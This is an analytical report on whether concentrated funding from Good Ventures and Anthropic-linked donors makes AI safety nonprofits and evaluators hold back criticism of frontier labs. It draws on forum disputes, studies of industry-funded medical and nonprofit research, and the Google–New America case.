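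A similar argument applies to the new money from Anthropic. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, made AI safety one of its main causes. Some of its members grew rich working at AI companies and are starting to donate to the nonprofits that oversee those companies. Even if nobody asks for favors, donors who think Anthropic is good for the world will tend to like evaluations and policy ideas that are compatible with its continued growth, and see less merit in groups that want to stop it. Some employees will disagree and fund the critics, but the argument still holds if most of the money comes from donors who favor the company.

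Transformer's predictions in March 2026 partly fit this argument. It thought PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, was unlikely to receive much. But it also expected little for the Abundance Institute, which it classed as industry-friendly and which donors who only wanted to protect their shares might be glad to fund. The pattern seems to reflect a shared worldview more than a financial calculation, although working at Anthropic may have helped form that worldview.

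Selection is very hard to distinguish from sincere agreement by looking at grantees, because the selected grantees are sincere. The evidence has to come from funders' choices. If groups that recommend binding limits on AI grow more slowly than the rest of the field, that would fit the selection argument, but a simpler explanation would be that those groups run weak campaigns. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of withholding funding from her group to serve Anthropic's interests, but Coefficient might simply think the group is ineffective.

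A more informative test is whether funders with no stake in Anthropic turn down the same groups. If they do, financial interest is probably not the explanation. Another useful test is how a funder responds when a grantee changes its mind. After Winkle eventually identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies canceled his contracts. If a funder renews a grant after a similar change of mind, that is good evidence that it isn't selecting for agreement.

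Both tests need records of refusals, which funders rarely publish. Without these records, an outsider can at least check which subjects receive funding, much as *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) looked for topical bias in research with industry ties.

Selection can happen even when there are many funders. Several drug companies with the same interest produced the result in cardiology, and twenty AI safety funders with the same tastes could do the same. A dominant funder makes the problem worse because a group it rejects may never get started, whereas when funders' tastes vary, a group needs only one of them to accept it. A donor who wants to weaken selection should therefore consider groups that other funders have refused. Giving the same money to a well-funded evaluator may make that evaluator more willing to speak freely, but it doesn't help the groups that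 never got started.

### Faster growth for the chosen groups

Money also helps the selected groups publish more, train more people and shape what newcomers believe. Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation of this process in which funding does not affect any researcher's judgment.

In a simulation, twenty researchers compare a treatment that works 50% of the time with one that works 45% of the time. Some use methods that make the worse treatment look better than it is, and a company pays for extra trials by researchers who use these methods. From time to time, a newcomer replaces a researcher and copies the methods of an existing one, with productive researchers more likely to be copied. The more money the company gives out, the less often the community settles on the better treatment.

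Holman and Bruner then added an independent funder. When the funder supported the most productive researchers, it made matters worse, because the company's money had helped make the researchers it favored productive. The community did significantly better when the funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

Having more funders does not necessarily make organizations more independent. A new AI safety funder that looks for long publication lists and experienced staff will mostly find groups that Coefficient has already paid to grow. SFF's practice of consulting established organizations about disputed grants could have a similar effect. Donors will find it difficult to discount a group's record because of who paid for it, but they can compare what groups achieved per dollar instead of in total.

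The simulation assumes that the company favors the wrong answer. If Coefficient has mostly backed the better research, the growth of its grantees has spread good methods. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because in both, former staff of a few groups sit on the panels, run the training programs and review one another's work.

### Shared friends, careers and worldview

Friendships and career hopes can also keep people from criticizing a lab. An evaluator's staff may have friends at Anthropic, for example, or hope to work there. Transformer quotes Holden Karnofsky's remark that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. Having more funders doesn't remove the risk of losing a friend or a job offer, because another grant can't make up for either.

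Conflict-of-interest rules address part of this problem. When an investigator has a close tie to a grantee, Coefficient Giving may tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the case. It also generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards. These rules work for individual ties, but they can't do much about a belief that nearly everyone at the funder shares.

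People also can't easily tell whether such a belief came from the evidence or from their surroundings. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (abrahamrowe, 2026) describes a pull toward well-paid jobs close to power, and commenters on the post discuss whether AI money corrupts people. Ben West thought the people he knew of who had moved into building more capable models were already inclined to find such work acceptable. Another commenter, calebp, replied that thoughtful people who had been corrupted would still give reasons that were hard to dismiss. They may both be right, in which case asking people about their motives won't do much to show whether money changed their views.

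Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the news nonprofit ProPublica, warns newsrooms in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) that larger corporate gifts bring a greater temptation to go easy on the giver. He is far less concerned about people who have grown rich from AI, because there will be many of them with varying motives. That is reasonable for newsrooms, which can draw on donors with all sorts of interests, but it is less reassuring for an AI safety group whose new donors work at the same company, know the same people and take advice from the same few grantmakers.

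## Whether AI safety grantees hold back

Most of the direct evidence about Good Ventures and its grantees comes from online arguments in 2024 and 2025, after the foundation stopped funding several kinds of work. The loudest critics had lost its funding or been turned down by its advisers, and the people who answered them had helped decide where the money went. Neither side is neutral, so it matters who saw what they describe and who was guessing.

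### The 2024 withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. Alexander Berger apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and wrote that relying heavily on one funder was a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety. He thought more funders would make the field's income steadier, partly by diversifying its sources and partly by reducing the time and energy Good Ventures had to devote to being by far the largest funder.

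The announcement did not list what Good Ventures was dropping. Berger's one example of a new area it would not enter was research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Readers worked out most of the rest. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities reported losing support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Another funder agreed to fund the insect work through 2026, but the group's other projects in those areas had no secure money. It thought it had probably also lost significant funding for work on digital sentience, but called that estimate speculative.

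The withdrawal also affected people who work on AI safety. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had earlier cut funding for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong, and that it now apparently could not recommend any grant to Lightcone. He thought Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions rather than just choosing fewer priorities. Moskovitz replied that he had needed to make broad decisions because he could not know every grantee but still felt responsible for all of them.

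Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. It became willing to support work on digital minds and to consider, case by case, more proposals in right-of-center AI policy and a few smaller areas. Open Philanthropy said it did not consider this a huge change, because it was already working with more donors who could fund such work.

These events show that a grantee can lose its main funder because of what it works on or whom it associates with, with little warning and no published rule to consult. They do not show that anyone lost money for criticizing Good Ventures. Still, a grantee that doesn't know what could end its funding will probably be more cautious than it needs to be.

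### What Moskovitz said about a chilling effect

Habryka gave his fullest account to Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton in the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He said Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, according to Habryka, a project had to be good and *obviously* safe for the funder's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided and said Habryka was unhappy about that too. Open Philanthropy declined to send a guest but supplied a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

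Moskovitz had already answered a similar account in the discussion of the 2024 announcement. He wrote that "PR risk" was too narrow a frame, and that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all scarcer than money. He also didn't want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* guessed that Moskovitz had cut ties mainly because he objected morally to views in the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, and less because of reputation. The commenter admitted to knowing little of the background, but the guess fits Moskovitz's remark about giving people a platform better than Habryka's version does.

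For a grantee the difference is smaller than it looks. Someone who hosts a controversial speaker might lose the grant under either explanation.

In the same exchange, Moskovitz made the remark that seems most damaging to the funder. He told Habryka that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", that he had not intended it, and that he would try to mitigate it. They were discussing people who worked at Open Philanthropy, not grantees, and Moskovitz said he was relying on Habryka, a critic, for how those people felt because he did not work in the office himself. The remark still bears on grantees indirectly, because an investigator who is nervous about what Good Ventures will accept may pass that nervousness on.

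Moskovitz also explained why he said little. He thought each further explanation gave people more to attack, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". This is an understandable reaction to a long and unpleasant comment thread, but it leaves grantees to guess at what he doesn't explain.

Habryka and Moskovitz both said they wanted more funders. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a system he designed to help additional donors give money. A commenter objected that Jaan Tallinn was the natural person to pay for those projects, and that Open Philanthropy's money would have made them less independent. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that staff might have dissuaded Habryka, and accepted much of the responsibility for lost time.

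Readers also suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker with a single large gift. Moskovitz had proposed this himself, but his team told him that critics would hold him responsible for the grants anyway. He said he might return to the idea if real plurality proved impossible.

### Whether criticism costs money

Habryka made the most direct claim in November 2024, in a footnote to his reply on *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), a discussion started by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. He accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics. His "honest best guess" was that this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through. He thought criticizing Open Philanthropy would also hurt the chances of a grant, but much less.

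He had earlier said that grantees could criticize OpenAI fairly safely, because Open Philanthropy's relationship with that company had already broken down. He considered criticizing Anthropic "slightly risky", especially for someone who said outright that the company was harmful or should stop. He added that he saw worse problems elsewhere, and warned readers that he was speculating about people who had reasons to hide their motives.

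Other commenters made related claims, of varying quality.

| Claim | Who made it | Basis | Relation to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy stopped funding Lightcone's other projects | Habryka | First-hand | Lost funding |
| Criticizing Good Ventures endangers a grant | Habryka | His own guess | Lost funding |
| Open Philanthropy tried to block people from explaining AI risk to policymakers | A forum commenter | Says they saw it, but names no case | Not stated |
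| Open Philanthropy makes public advocacy harder because it might hurt Anthropic | Another commenter | Complaints heard from a few people | Not stated |
| Open Philanthropy would not explore a pause in AI development | Holly Elmore, PauseAI US | First-hand | Turned down |
| It refused in order to serve Anthropic | Elmore | Her inference | Turned down |

Nobody in the table describes losing a grant after criticizing the funder. The commenter who described blocked efforts guessed that Open Philanthropy would call the messengers too inexperienced, and conceded that there were real trade-offs and that the blocking had become less severe. They also complained of an "intellectual monoculture" in which people checked with one another before acting. They doubted, for example, that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk would have happened if its organizer had been closer to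 Open Philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy employee recalled that staff had been excited about the statement and had spent time finding signatories. Both could be right, since staff could have helped with the statement even if someone closer to Open Philanthropy would not have started it.

Habryka's other guesses help show how far to trust this one. He claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of center. Muehlhauser called that a long way from the truth, but after a reader noticed that Muehlhauser's post had avoided the point, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy. Habryka had also guessed, with a good deal of uncertainty, that Redwood Research could not get Open Philanthropy's money if it tried. Redwood is now one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees. The funder may have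 changed its mind in between, but Habryka seems to be a well-connected observer who sees real constraints and tends to overstate them.

Complaints from people who have lost a grant are hard to interpret, because these people have a grievance but also less to lose by speaking. Most public complaints would come from former grantees if current ones were afraid, but also if the complaints were mostly resentment. One participant in the 2024 discussion reported what Open Philanthropy's staff had been told but withheld the sources to keep the account anonymous. This is slight evidence of caution, though it comes from one person whose connection to the funder is unknown.

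### Elmore's charge

Elmore's accusation is the most serious because it concerns the frontier lab with which the funder has the closest ties. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she said that Open Philanthropy would not fund her group "for political reasons". In a later post, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA and please donate to*, she wrote that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause, and that she now knows it did so to serve Anthropic's interests. She also accused its staff of lying to her.

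She knows first-hand what they told her, but she inferred the motive herself and offered no document or witness to support it. The ties she has in mind are real. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their* reports a further one, that Dario Amodei was once a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's main public defense, once sat on Anthropic's board. Such ties make a bad motive possible, but they don't show why Open Philanthropy said no. A careful funder would want an outsider to review a refusal like this one.

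A commenter on Elmore's later post argued that some people will reject her strategy in good faith, because they disagree about how effective a pause movement would be, how much useful safety work can happen inside labs and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore replied that the disagreement went deeper, and that people in effective altruism took it for granted that AI safety meant staying on good terms with the labs. If she is right, the problem could exist without anyone having lied, and it is closer to a selection effect than to corruption.

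Other funders' choices provide a little evidence here. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announces a $200,000 grant, a fifth of what Elmore hoped to raise for the year. Elmore has also named SFF as a funder. At least two other grantmakers therefore thought the group worth supporting, which counts against the idea that it was too weak for anyone to fund. But most of SFF's money has come from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, so a financial interest in the company evidently does not stop a donor from funding a group that wants to halt its work.

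Elmore thinks her group's funding is healthier than that of most effective altruism charities because it comes from more than one source. This may help explain why she is so blunt, but she may also have been blunt to begin with.

### The funder's reply and its list of examples

Muehlhauser gave the fullest reply to the critics. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declines most of the opportunities it sees, for many reasons, and that most guesses about why it refused a particular group are wrong. He said it considers disagreement normal and had funded hundreds of people who disputed major premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk. He himself considered the labs' safety precautions inadequate. He said that Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly advocate policies that nearly all frontier labs seem to oppose, and that several regularly criticize the labs in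 official communications, though he thought this happened "too infrequently".

He also said that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures and had moved tens of millions of dollars of their money to work on catastrophic risks in the past year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. These donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so a grantee could not count on their support. He acknowledged that some organizations may prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies.

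A reader asked for examples of official criticism and of the policies. Muehlhauser followed up with a colleague's 32-entry list of staff and grantees criticizing frontier labs, which he called a convenience sample.

| Entries | Number | Probable target |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X by Open Philanthropy's own staff | 6 | Mostly OpenAI |
| Posts on X from 11 other accounts | 20 | Mostly OpenAI |
| Stephen Casper's critique of Anthropic's interpretability research, and a post on X from the day that research appeared | 2 | Anthropic |
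| A safety index for which grantees graded companies | 1 | Several labs, including Anthropic |
| An open letter on whistleblowing that grantees signed | 1 | AI companies in general |
| Posts by two journalists, later withdrawn | 2 | Not counted |

The list gives links without descriptions, so this report infers the targets of the first two groups from the posts' dates. Each link to X contains a number that encodes the time of posting. Of the 26 posts in those groups, 20 date from either May 17 to June 6 or September 25 to October 1, 2024. In the first period, senior safety staff left OpenAI, and the company faced criticism for exit agreements that barred former employees from disparaging it. In the second, its chief technology officer resigned and news emerged that it planned to become a for-profit company. A few of the posts may well be about something else.

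By this count, only 4 of the 30 valid entries clearly include Anthropic in their criticism, and just 2 single it out. Those two concern a research method, a much milder subject than whether the company should exist. None of the 30 is known to criticize Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures, though Muehlhauser's colleague was not looking for such criticism. The list therefore supports Muehlhauser's claim that people can take Open Philanthropy's money and attack a frontier lab. It provides little evidence about Habryka's narrower claim that OpenAI was a safe target, Anthropic a slightly risky one and Good Ventures a dangerous one. The pattern in the list is what we would expect if Habryka's ranking were right, but also if OpenAI simply gave people more to complain about that year.

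The list has other weaknesses. Nearly all the entries come from personal accounts, though the reader had asked about official communications. Muehlhauser withdrew the two journalists after Habryka pointed out that Open Philanthropy had not funded their section of Vox, and offered a post by a grantee instead. Another entry came from an employee of the Alignment Research Center, which had received money from Open Philanthropy in 2022 but had for a time avoided it because of conflicts of interest.

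Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI, wrote six of the 20 posts by people outside the funder, making him the most frequent critic on the funder's own list. Habryka had described FAR AI as less dependent on Open Philanthropy than other groups. This suggests that less dependent grantees may criticize more freely, but it is only one case.

In a later comment, Muehlhauser explained why groups that Coefficient rates highly can still be short of money. The first reason he listed was that some are trying to diversify their funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer. A group that accepts a funding gap for this reason must value funder diversity quite a lot, but it may only be protecting itself against another withdrawal like the one in 2024, rather than seeking freedom to speak.

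### What better evidence would look like

Public examples can show that some grantees criticize labs, but not how many reports grantees softened or never wrote. A better test would compare Coefficient's grantees with similar experts it does not fund, by what share of each group's criticisms of labs are aimed at Anthropic. If the share were 10% for grantees and 35% for the other experts, the gap would be worrying, though a selection effect could produce it without anyone holding back.

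Nobody appears to have published a survey asking AI safety grantees whether they hold back. The closest is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field about its mistakes. Common answers included insularity, support for the leading AI companies and too little independent thought. But the interviewer did not ask about funders, and people can fail to think independently for reasons unrelated to money. The sample was also not necessarily representative, and the interviewees reached no consensus.

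Funders elsewhere already run suitable surveys. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, sent its first anonymous survey in July 2024 to people it had worked with during grant investigations. Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2025)* (2026) comes from a survey that an outside organization, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, ran for the British foundation. The survey covered applicants as well as grantees, and rejected applicants may see things that grantees don't. Under Coefficient's own guidance, staff should survey grantees anonymously, so Coefficient may have useful answers that it could publish.

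A survey of whether grantees hold back should ask about specific events, because respondents may say yes out of politeness to a general question such as "Do you feel free to criticize your funders?" It should ask whether, in the past year, they dropped or softened a public statement because of how a funder might react, and whether the statement concerned the funder, Anthropic or another lab. Former staff should get the same questions.

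Anonymity is difficult in a field this small, where a budget and a research topic may be enough to identify someone. One solution is to have each respondent secretly toss a coin, answer yes on heads regardless of the truth, and answer honestly on tails. A yes therefore doesn't show that the person held back. If 60% of all answers are yes, about 50 percentage points come from people who tossed heads and the other 10 from people who tossed tails. Since only about half the respondents tossed tails, about 20% of grantees have held back.

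The protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 100 respondents, the margin of error on that 20% is about 19 points either way, compared with about 8 points for an ordinary anonymous survey. A survey run by an outside firm that people trust would probably be better, with the coin method in reserve if too few reply.

Researchers could also compare what organizations publish before and after their funding changes. Suppose Coefficient's share of a group's funding falls from 80% to 30%, and the group's criticisms of Anthropic rise from one a year to four. If criticisms by similar groups with unchanged funding rose from one to two over the same period, the extra increase is two a year. Researchers could then check the group's criticisms of OpenAI, because a group that has just become bolder should criticize both companies more.

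The reason for the change in funding matters too. A group that Good Ventures has just dropped may be angry, and many of the groups it dropped in 2024 work on animals and have little to say about AI labs. Cases where a grantee gains a new donor for unrelated reasons would give clearer evidence. The expected wave of gifts from Anthropic's employees would allow the opposite test, whether groups say less about the company once its staff fund them, but someone would have to start counting the groups' statements about it before the gifts arrive.

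## What studies of think tanks, medicine and other nonprofits show

Researchers have studied similar worries in medicine, think tanks and charities. Most of them ask whether a funder's interest shifts what the recipient says. A donor who wants to diversify an organization's income also needs to know whether having more funders makes that shift smaller. There is plenty of evidence that it matters who the funders are, but very little on whether it matters how many there are, and none of the large studies tests this.

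### Company money in medicine

Medicine has the best data because many trials test the same treatments with different funders. The standard summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues. It covers 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers include more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. For example, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would.

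The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the gap. Manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better at concealing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Part of the gap therefore seems to arise in the write-up, which is also the part of an AI evaluation that most people read.

The review's main weakness is that companies choose what to test. If they mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, or test them against weak competitors, their results will look better even if no one distorted them. Lundh and colleagues also rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality, and their search ended in 2015.

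*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over its competitors looked 49% larger when its maker sponsored the trial. The difference was especially large in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo.

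| Paroxetine's maker | Patients who improved on paroxetine | Patients who improved on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved in the trial | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Most of the overall effect comes from publication, because trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. The effect mostly disappeared when Oostrom included unpublished trials, and it was smaller among trials that researchers had publicly registered in advance. Patients and dosages were similar regardless of who funded the trial, at least on the characteristics Oostrom could observe. The study covers only psychiatric drugs, and only 54 of its 509 trials were not sponsored by the maker of any drug tested, so the comparison with independent research rests on relatively few trials.

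Both studies examine who the funder is, and their findings apply well to an evaluator that a frontier lab pays to test its own model. Like a drug company, the lab sells the product being tested, and an unwelcome report can go unpublished. The bias could be larger than in medicine, because AI evaluators have fewer agreed measures than psychiatrists do and no comparable registry for detecting unpublished reports.

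Good Ventures is a much looser match. It sells nothing, and its backers have arranged not to profit personally from their Anthropic stake, so applying the 27% or the 49% to its grantees would be a mistake. But Oostrom's result suggests looking for a funder's influence in finished work that was never published.

### Corporate gifts to nonprofits

Company foundations' gifts to charities resemble AI safety funding more than drug companies' trials do, because the charities usually aren't studying the donor's product. Before finalizing most rules, US federal agencies must publish a proposal and consider public comments. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments that 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits submitted between 2003 and 2016 with tax records of gifts from the companies' foundations.

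A company and a nonprofit were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule if the company's foundation had given to the nonprofit that year or the year before. With the strictest statistical controls, the figure was 46%. Even the larger effect is tiny in absolute terms, about one extra case a year for every 750 pairs of companies and nonprofits, because most pairs have no rule that concerns them both. Under the strictest controls, gifts made just after the comments had no such association, so an ongoing relationship between the company and the nonprofit probably doesn't fully explain the result.

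After a gift, the nonprofit's comments were also 3% to 6% of a standard deviation more similar to the donor's. This shift is small, since even 6% would move a comment from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. The result was only marginally significant when Bertrand and colleagues compared the same company and nonprofit over time.

They also scored how negative each comment was about the proposed rule, to check that recipients weren't using a donor's words to argue against the donor. Donors and recipients differed in tone about as much as other pairs did. The evidence that gifts affect whether a nonprofit speaks is therefore considerably better than the evidence that they change its position.

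The comments seem to help the donor. When a recent recipient of a company's donations also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company 33% more often in these cases.

The two main explanations are that nonprofits trade their comments for money, or that companies pick out nonprofits that happen to agree with them at the time and help them afford to speak. The data can't fully separate the two. The second would be a selection effect, but it could still mislead a regulator who thinks the nonprofit is disinterested.

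Some cases in the paper are harder to explain innocently. The St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights group, had opposed fossil fuel interests in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. When its president asked Peabody Coal about a missing grant, the company reportedly replied that it gave money only to its friends and that the branch had "talked bad about coal". Nobody in AI safety has publicly reported a similar reply from a funder.

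*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that politics may motivate 6.3% of corporate charity. The share is presumably lower for foundations, if they have no products to defend. But the average is little reassurance to evaluators and watchdogs, because their work could affect a donor's business, and politically motivated money goes to groups that can do that.

*Hall of Mirrors* examines who the funder is, and its results apply only partly to Good Ventures. The companies it studied had a direct stake in the rules, whereas a report on Anthropic affects Good Ventures' backers through a shareholding at most. Many AI safety groups also do research and policy work, and Bertrand and colleagues found that gifts did less to prompt comments from research and policy nonprofits. This is only weak reassurance, because the result was marginally significant at best. The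 study applies much better to the expected grants from Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund.

### Inside think tanks

Statistics on public comments can't show how people inside an organization decide what to say. Egeland and Pelopidas, of Sciences Po in Paris, interviewed people who work on nuclear weapons policy. They describe censorship, self-censorship and a filtering of perspectives in which money influences whose views are heard. In one case, a project ended after a funder intervened.

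Interviews like these can show that funders interfere, but not how often. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and the study had no comparison group because every think tank it reviewed took money from interested parties, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023). The program where Egeland and Pelopidas work refuses such money, so they avoid one conflict of interest but have their own position on funding to defend.

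Their study also concerns who the funders are. In one respect it applies to AI safety better than the medical research does, because policy papers on nuclear weapons, like those on AI, consist largely of judgment and have no trial results to check their conclusions against. But unlike the nuclear industry, Good Ventures has no contracts to lose.

### Barry Lynn's departure from New America

The 2017 dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, is unusually well documented because both sides' emails became public. Google had given New America over $21 million, according to Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017). Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, was another major donor. His Schmidt Sciences now funds AI safety research. Barry Lynn ran New America's Open Markets program, which argued that Google and other large companies had too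 much market power.

In June 2016, Open Markets held a conference on monopolies with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Google was concerned beforehand that nobody would represent its views. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, wrote to Lynn that the organization was trying to expand its relationship with Google. She urged him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others", according to a news report excerpted on the blog Progress Pond.

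In the summer of 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion, and Lynn published a statement applauding the decision. Lynn said this angered Schmidt (Common Dreams, 2017). Within days Slaughter told Lynn that the time had come for Open Markets and New America "to part ways". The team had nearly ten employees and unpaid fellows, according to Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, which summarizes the New York Times report that broke the story. Talks about making Open Markets independent followed and lasted about two months. New America fired Lynn on August 30, the day the Times published its story.

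The Intercept (2017) obtained emails in which Lynn told his superiors that he and his program had lost their place because of pressure from Google. His colleague Sarah Miller told Axios what Slaughter had told Lynn about a message from Schmidt. Her account passed through several people before it reached a reporter, so it adds little to Lynn's own.

New America (2017) called it "absolutely false" that Google had lobbied to expel the Open Markets program because of Lynn's statement. Slaughter said that Open Markets had worked at New America for more than ten years, so Google already knew its position. She attributed the expulsion to Lynn's repeated failure to meet the organization's standards of openness and "institutional collegiality". New America published three of her emails to Lynn but not his replies. Its executive vice president described the plan to make Open Markets independent as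 a mutual decision, though Lynn's firing was plainly not mutual.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. New America denied that Google had lobbied over one statement, but not that its leaders worried about Google's money. The 2016 email shows that Slaughter was worried a year before the fine. Because the chief executive was already so worried, Schmidt would hardly have needed to ask for anything. Lynn may also have been a difficult colleague, but someone who keeps upsetting a major donor is likely to seem uncollegial to colleagues whose programs that donor funds. In New America's favor, it had housed a critic of large companies for a decade, and it tried to keep his team together elsewhere.

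Slaughter's phrase "funding for others" also points to a problem missing from the earlier model of self-censorship. Lynn's program, Open Markets, made the statements, but other programs at New America stood to lose the money. Open Markets could have been in trouble even if it had taken nothing from Google. A donor who supports one outspoken project inside a larger organization should therefore look at the whole organization's funders.

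Like the studies, the case is suggestive rather than conclusive, and it is mainly evidence about who funds an organization, with little about how many funders it has. The $21 million is a running total, so it doesn't show what share of New America's yearly income came from Google. *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* (Hackett, 2017) lists Google and Schmidt as separate donors, but both had reason to dislike Lynn's statement, so for this purpose they were effectively one source.

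Of the evidence from outside AI, this case is probably the most similar to that of a watchdog whose donors hold shares in a lab. The money was philanthropic, the recipient did policy work, and one of the donors, Schmidt, owed much of his fortune to the company it criticized. But Schmidt also helped run that company. Good Ventures' backers don't run Anthropic, although Moskovitz was once an observer on its board.

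The affair also hurt New America, and that might make other organizations hesitate before dropping a critic. Cohen (2018) describes an exhausted Slaughter returning from vacation to a bewildered staff after a week of national scandal.

### Whether more funders would help

The closest thing to a test of whether the number of funders matters is a comparison by Lesser and colleagues of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses this analysis, which included 35 studies that tested the drinks' effects directly, for instance in human trials. Industry alone paid for 16 of them, and none of those had an unfavorable result. Of the other 19, which had either mixed funding or no industry money, 7 had an unfavorable result.

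Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time. But the comparison puts mixed funding and no industry funding in the same group, so all seven unfavorable studies could have come from researchers who took no industry money. In that case, a second funder would have made no difference.

Adding funders who share the same interest can fail to make an organization more independent. Save the Children campaigned for soda taxes in several parts of the United States, then abruptly stopped in 2010. Bertrand and colleagues recount that it had received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo the year before. The timing doesn't prove that the money was the reason, but a soda tax would have hurt both companies, even though they are rivals.

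In its leaked 1994 budget, the oil company Mobil's foundation recommended giving $15,000 to the American Council on Science and Health, partly because the council's director often argued against "so-called 'public interest' groups". The budget also lists the previous year's gifts from seven other oil and chemical companies, each between $10,000 and $25,000. Counting only those eight gifts, the council had an effective number of funders of 7.0, and its largest funder supplied 24%. Almost any AI safety group would be glad to have funding spread this widely, but all eight companies would presumably have welcomed the same opinions about chemicals and pollution.

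Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 83% when comparing companies' trials only with one another, and 39% when the comparisons included trials without a sponsor. This is probably because a rival company benefits from the opposite result, while a university or government agency has no preferred result. Having funders with opposing interests therefore doesn't make any one trial neutral, but a reader who sees trials from both sides can allow for the bias in each.

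This is an argument for AI evaluators to have different funders from one another, with some relying on Anthropic's backers and others on OpenAI's, even if each evaluator has only one funder. The argument is weaker for dangers that all the labs would rather play down.

The largest body of research on diversification concerns financial health rather than speech. Hung and Hager pooled 40 earlier studies and found that nonprofits with more diverse revenue were in slightly better financial health on average. According to an article in Nonprofit Quarterly, having several income sources reduces the harm from losing one, but adding an unpredictable source can make total income less steady, much as mutual funds are riskier than a savings account.

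The main weakness of such studies for donors is that they usually count types of revenue, such as donations, contracts and fees. A think tank with grants from ten foundations would look undiversified, while one funded by a billionaire and a government contract would look fairly diverse. The finding doesn't depend on the funder having anything to sell, so in that respect it applies to Good Ventures' grantees. It modestly supports the idea that diversification helps a group survive a funder's departure. Under the earlier model, diversification may also help the group speak out, but the studies didn't measure that.

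Researchers could probably use the data behind *Hall of Mirrors* to test whether the number of funders matters, if they added each nonprofit's total income and its other donors. They could check whether a company's gift has less effect on a nonprofit's comments when the company supplies 5% of its income than when it supplies 50%, and whether unrelated donors reduce that effect more than donors from the same industry do. The effect on whether nonprofits comment may be large enough for such a test, but the effect on what they write was barely detectable in the full sample, so splitting the sample further might be inconclusive.

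## Checking the independence of organizations that test AI models

An evaluator can have many unrelated funders and still depend on the company it tests, because that company decides who sees its unreleased models and internal records. Besides asking who pays the evaluator, a donor should therefore ask who provides the models and computing power it uses, who can edit or block its reports, where its staff worked before and where they go next, and how much of this information it makes public.

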